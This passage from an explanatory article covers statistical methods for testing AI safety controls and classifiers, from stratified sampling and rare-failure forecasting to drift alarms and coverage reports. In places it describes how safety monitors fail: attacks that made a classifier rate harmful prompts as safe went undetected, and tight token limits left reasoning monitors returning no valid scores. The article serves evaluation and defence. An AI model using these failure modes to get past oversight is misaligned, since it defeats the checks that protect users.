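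All of these limits apply only to the kind of traffic the test prompts came from. Kaur points out that a test with no failures puts no limit on failures in use unless something links the test prompts to users' prompts. A control could fail on every prompt of a kind that is missing from the test but common among users. When Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries, prompts within the benchmarks were over three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. The comparison covers ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.

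### Testing rare slices heavily

A random sample of real traffic makes that link, but most of it will be common, low-risk prompts. In **stratified sampling**, the developer decides how many prompts to test from each slice and then weights the results by the slices' shares of traffic. The estimated overall failure rate is

R̂ = Σ wₛ p̂ₛ,

where wₛ is the share of traffic in slice s and p̂ₛ is the failure rate observed there. If the developer tests nₛ prompts from each slice, the variance of the estimate is

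Σ wₛ² pₛ(1 − pₛ) / nₛ.

The square root of the variance is the standard error, and the true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

The invented example at the start had short chats (70% of traffic, 0.5% failure rate), long conversations (20%, 4%) and long pasted documents (10%, 30%). The table shows three ways to divide 3,000 test prompts among them.

| Division of prompts | Short chats | Long conversations | Pasted documents | Standard error of overall rate |
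|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to traffic | 2,100 | 600 | 300 | 0.33 points |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.25 points |
| Optimal | 1,102 | 875 | 1,023 | 0.25 points |

A proportional test would need about 5,300 prompts to match the equal test's precision. The equal test also measures pasted documents, the riskiest slice, more precisely, with a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 2.6.

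The optimal division follows a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators* (2025) explains that the sample from each slice should be proportional to the slice's size multiplied by its standard deviation. Here, the standard deviation is √[pₛ(1 − pₛ)]. *TS-Neyman* (2026) notes that the standard deviations aren't known in advance, so they have to be calculated from the same samples used for the estimate.

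This can go wrong in safety tests when a small pilot finds no failures in a slice, because the estimated standard deviation is then zero and the rule assigns no more prompts to that slice. A developer can avoid this by setting a minimum number of prompts per slice. For instance, if every slice gets 300 prompts and none produces a failure, each slice's failure rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence.

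If each of those limits has 95% confidence and there are ten slices with independent tests, the chance that all ten limits are correct could be as low as 60%. Using 99.5% confidence for each slice raises that chance to at least 95%, but it also raises the limit after a test with no failures from 3/n to 5.3/n.

Stratified results are also easier to update. If pasted documents grow to 30% of traffic and short chats fall to 50%, the developer can recalculate the overall failure rate as 10.05% without running new tests, as long as the prompts within each slice haven't changed.

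### Kinds of prompts missing from the sample

Weighting works only for slices that the developer knows about. To estimate how much traffic falls outside them, a developer can use a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised, and Good published in 1953, to estimate the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees belongs to a new species. The **Good–Turing estimate** is

f₁ / n,

where n is the number of conversations in a random sample and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If 150 kinds appear exactly once among 10,000 conversations, about 1.5% of future traffic belongs to kinds that are not in the sample.

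This works because any conversation in the sample can be treated as the next to arrive. If it is taken out, its kind is missing from the remaining 9,999 only if that kind appeared once in the full sample. This is true of 150 of the 10,000 conversations, or 1.5%.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error is at most about 0.617/n for n conversations, whatever the mix of kinds. For 10,000 conversations, the typical error is at most about 0.8 percentage points.

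The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind of conversation. If a developer sorts all conversations into 20 broad topics, probably none will appear exactly once, so the estimate will be zero. If every distinct wording is its own kind, nearly all of them will appear once, and the estimate will be close to 100%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that software inflates the estimate in this way when it fails to group paraphrases.

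Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured this dependence on data from wearable motion sensors. They sorted the data into 14 activities, then split the activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity, which gave 44 and then 78 kinds. The share of use in poorly represented kinds rose each time. With still finer divisions, about 95% of expected use belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples.

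A kind of prompt is useful for testing a safety control if the control's failure rate is roughly constant within it. "Programming" is too broad if the control handles short questions well but fails on whole repositories. The five-example threshold in Pal and colleagues' study is also a useful precaution, because a kind that appears once in the sample no longer counts as unseen, but one test prompt gives almost no information about its failure rate.

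A developer can count kinds of failure instead of kinds of prompts. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure that testing has not yet found. The method also deals with the common problem of stopping tests too early. A developer who checks an ordinary estimate after every batch and stops as soon as it looks low enough is likely to stop when it is low by chance.

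Their solution resembles a series of bets. To test whether the chance of a new kind of failure has dropped below u, a running score starts at 1 and is multiplied after each session by

1 + λ(u − z),

where z is 1 if the session shows a new kind of failure and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the size of the bet. With u = 10% and λ = 1, a session without a new kind of failure multiplies the score by 1.1, and a session with one multiplies it by 0.1. While the true chance is 10% or more, the score does not rise on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore check it after every session and stop when it reaches 20. In this simple version, 32 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure would be enough. Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting points, so that a run of early discoveries doesn't delay the result for too long.

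The method was tested on about 5,000 sessions from the SWE-chat collection of coding-agent work, with failures grouped into 538 kinds. It needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that fewer than 10% of future sessions would show a new kind of failure. That is a lot of testing for a weak guarantee, partly because new kinds kept appearing. When a cheap, imperfect labeller did most of the checking, the method needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions.

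The method counts a trivial new failure the same as a catastrophic one. Li and colleagues note that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to appear in a test could do unlimited damage.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A test can give some warning of rare failures before any occur. A model that refuses a request 100 times out of 100 may still have a one in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for every test query and use the highest values to predict the highest chance in a much larger set of queries.

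They rely on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. If p is the chance that the worst of n queries produces the behaviour, they assume that for large n

−ln(−ln p) = c + d ln n,

where c and d are constants. They estimate the constants by fitting a straight line to the ten riskiest queries in the test. In practice, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the factor is 0.75.

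| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, from 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

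Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would write one specific sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other harmful answers. A smaller test sampled full answers and searched them for a key term. In 75% of cases in that test, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single query is very risky.

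The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. It accounts for users sending more prompts but not different kinds of prompts, and Jones and colleagues did not test it on prompts whose distribution had shifted. They warn that attackers may adapt and that people may use models in new settings.

Later work does not remove this assumption. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, but the researchers took 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests and split them at random into test and deployment sets, so nearly every request would have had paraphrases in both. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the chance of extreme resource use in 12 models and found that it varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, so a forecast based on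 last year's prompts could be wrong even if it was precise.

### Alarms for changing traffic

After release, a developer needs a way to tell when users' prompts no longer resemble the test prompts. Labelling enough conversations to measure accuracy is slow, but a safety classifier already scores every prompt. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong tested an alarm that goes off when those scores change.

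The alarm uses the **Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic**. For each possible score x, the software compares the share of recent scores at or below x with the share of reference scores at or below x. The statistic is the largest difference:

D = max |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|.

If 98% of the reference scores are at or below 0.5 but only 70% of the latest 100 are, D is at least 0.28. The alarm sounds when D exceeds a threshold, which Leong set by running the alarm on unchanged traffic.

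Leong tested four classifiers on five constructed shifts, including paraphrases, mixed-language prompts and jailbreaks. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 from the shifted set. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the alarm sounded after the shift began and stayed silent on a matching stream without a shift. All the other runs failed because of false alarms, which sounded before the shift, on the unshifted stream, or both. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm sounded an average of about 40 prompts after the shift began.

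These shifts were easier to detect than most natural ones would be, because the traffic changed abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only some of the prompts changed, the alarm reached an 80% detection rate only when at least 20% of the prompts had shifted. A developer could run a separate alarm for each slice, so that the rest of the traffic doesn't hide a change in a small slice.

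Ordinary variety in prompts can also cause false alarms. When Leong tested one classifier on a mixture of harmless chats, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic reduced it to 2.6%, though even at a low rate, false alarms accumulate over repeated checks.

A change in the classifier's scores, like a change in the distance scores for prompts, does not prove that the classifier has become less accurate. A rise in harmful requests would change the scores even if the classifier caught every one. Accuracy can also fall without much change in the scores. Leong ran the alarm on 22 attacks designed to make one classifier rate harmful prompts as safe, and the alarm missed them in 38 of 40 runs. An alarm is therefore a reason to label a fresh random sample, but developers should also label samples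 at regular intervals when there is no alarm.

### Reweighting old examples

Leong tried to correct for a shift without new labels by using **conformal prediction**, in which a classifier returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The developer uses labelled examples to choose a threshold so that the set contains the correct label for, say, 90% of prompts. If the set contains both "safe" and "harmful", or neither, the system can send the prompt for further checks. The 90% guarantee holds only if new prompts resemble the labelled examples.

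When they don't, the developer can give more weight to the old examples that resemble current traffic:

weight of x = (how common prompts like x are now) / (how common they were among the labelled examples).

If pasted documents made up 10% of the labelled examples and now make up 30% of traffic, each labelled document gets a weight of 3, and each remaining example gets a weight of 70/90, or about 0.78.

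For real prompts, software has to estimate these weights. Leong trained a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones using the classifiers' internal representations, which contain hundreds or thousands of numbers per prompt. For three of the four classifiers, the model separated the two sets perfectly, so it treated every old example as completely unlike current traffic and gave them all the minimum weight. The reweighting had almost no effect because the weights were all equal, and the user got no warning that it had failed.

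When the prompts shifted to real jailbreaks, compressing the representations to 32 numbers raised the share of prompts whose set contained the correct label from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure how often the sets then contained both labels, so the improvement may have come with many more uncertain cases. All the labelled examples were harmless and all the new prompts were harmful, so the test also mixes a change in wording with a change in the share of harmful prompts.

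Reweighting the labelled set cannot make up for a type of prompt that is missing from it. If the set contains no pasted documents, for example, the developer has to label some to find out how the classifier handles them.

### When the prompts stay the same but the scores change

Scores can also shift because developers change how the model runs. Developers often store a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, or change the sampling temperature. Suppose a guard classifier calculates its score from two logits, and the logit for "harmful" is 2 higher than the logit for "safe". The score for "harmful" is 88% at temperature 1 and 73% at temperature 2, so a classifier with a threshold of 80% would flag the prompt at temperature 1 but not at temperature 2.

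Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured this effect in eight small language models answering multiple-choice questions. They ran the models at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, and aimed for answer sets that contained the correct answer 90% of the time. When they chose the threshold under the same settings, the sets contained it 90.2% of the time. With thresholds chosen under other combinations of precision and temperature, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst result was 50.8%. The questions and the trained models were the same throughout.

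The size and even the direction of the effect varied between models and datasets, so a developer can't apply a standard correction. The study did not test safety classifiers, but a threshold on a classifier's score also depends on stable scores.

Limiting the length of a monitor's answers can make it fail more completely. When Leong limited reasoning models to 16 tokens for scoring prompts, three of them returned no valid scores in 100 attempts because they had used all their tokens on reasoning. Software that reads an empty answer as "safe" would then let every prompt through. For half of its scores to be valid, OpenAI's o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts and 117 on harmful prompts with an attack added. A limit that seemed adequate on harmless prompts could therefore disable the monitor on attacks.

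### What a coverage report should contain

A developer can put these results into a short coverage report before release. The invented example below uses the equal division of 3,000 prompts and treats 1.5% of traffic as untested.

| Slice (invented figures) | Share of traffic | Failures / prompts | Failure rate (95% interval) | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 69% | 5 / 1,000 | 0.5% (0.2–1.2%) | 0.35 points |
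| Long conversations | 19.5% | 40 / 1,000 | 4% (2.9–5.4%) | 0.78 points |
| Long pasted documents | 10% | 300 / 1,000 | 30% (27–33%) | 3.00 points |
| Untested kinds | 1.5% | none | 0–100% | 0–1.5 points |

Coverage is 98.5%, and the overall failure rate is between 4.1% and 5.6%, with a sampling error of about half a percentage point on either side. The report should have separate tables for missed harmful prompts and blocked harmless ones. It should give the dates and source of the traffic sample, define the slices and kinds, and state the model version, system prompt, thresholds, precision and temperature used in the test.

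Exact counts matter because a percentage can hide what the developer counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an early model. Four of 328 prompts produced an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal, but the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt. If one bad answer was enough to count a prompt as a failure, the failure rate per answer could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. In nine public safety documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and tests, and none that reported the strength of the correlation between related results.

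Results from deliberate attacks belong in a separate section of the report because they can't be used to estimate a share of traffic. Kaur recommends counting a whole attack campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each one to the previous answer, has run one trial, so the rule of three does not apply to the 100 prompts.

Finally, the report should state in advance what will trigger a new test:

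- **A change in the system.** This includes a new model, system prompt, steering vector, threshold, precision, temperature or token limit.
- **A new use.** A new language, tool, type of file or group of customers can bring prompts that the old traffic did not contain.
- **More unfamiliar traffic.** The developer can sort recent conversations into the kinds already tested and retest if the share that fits none of them exceeds a set limit.
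- **Worse results on fresh labels.** A drift alarm should lead to a new labelled sample, and a higher failure rate in that sample should lead to a full retest.
- **A shift towards a risky slice.** Each percentage point of traffic that moves from short chats to pasted documents adds 0.295 points to the overall failure rate in the example. A developer who can accept an increase of one point should act when pasted documents have gained 3.4 points of traffic. Long conversations could gain over 28 points before they had the same effect.
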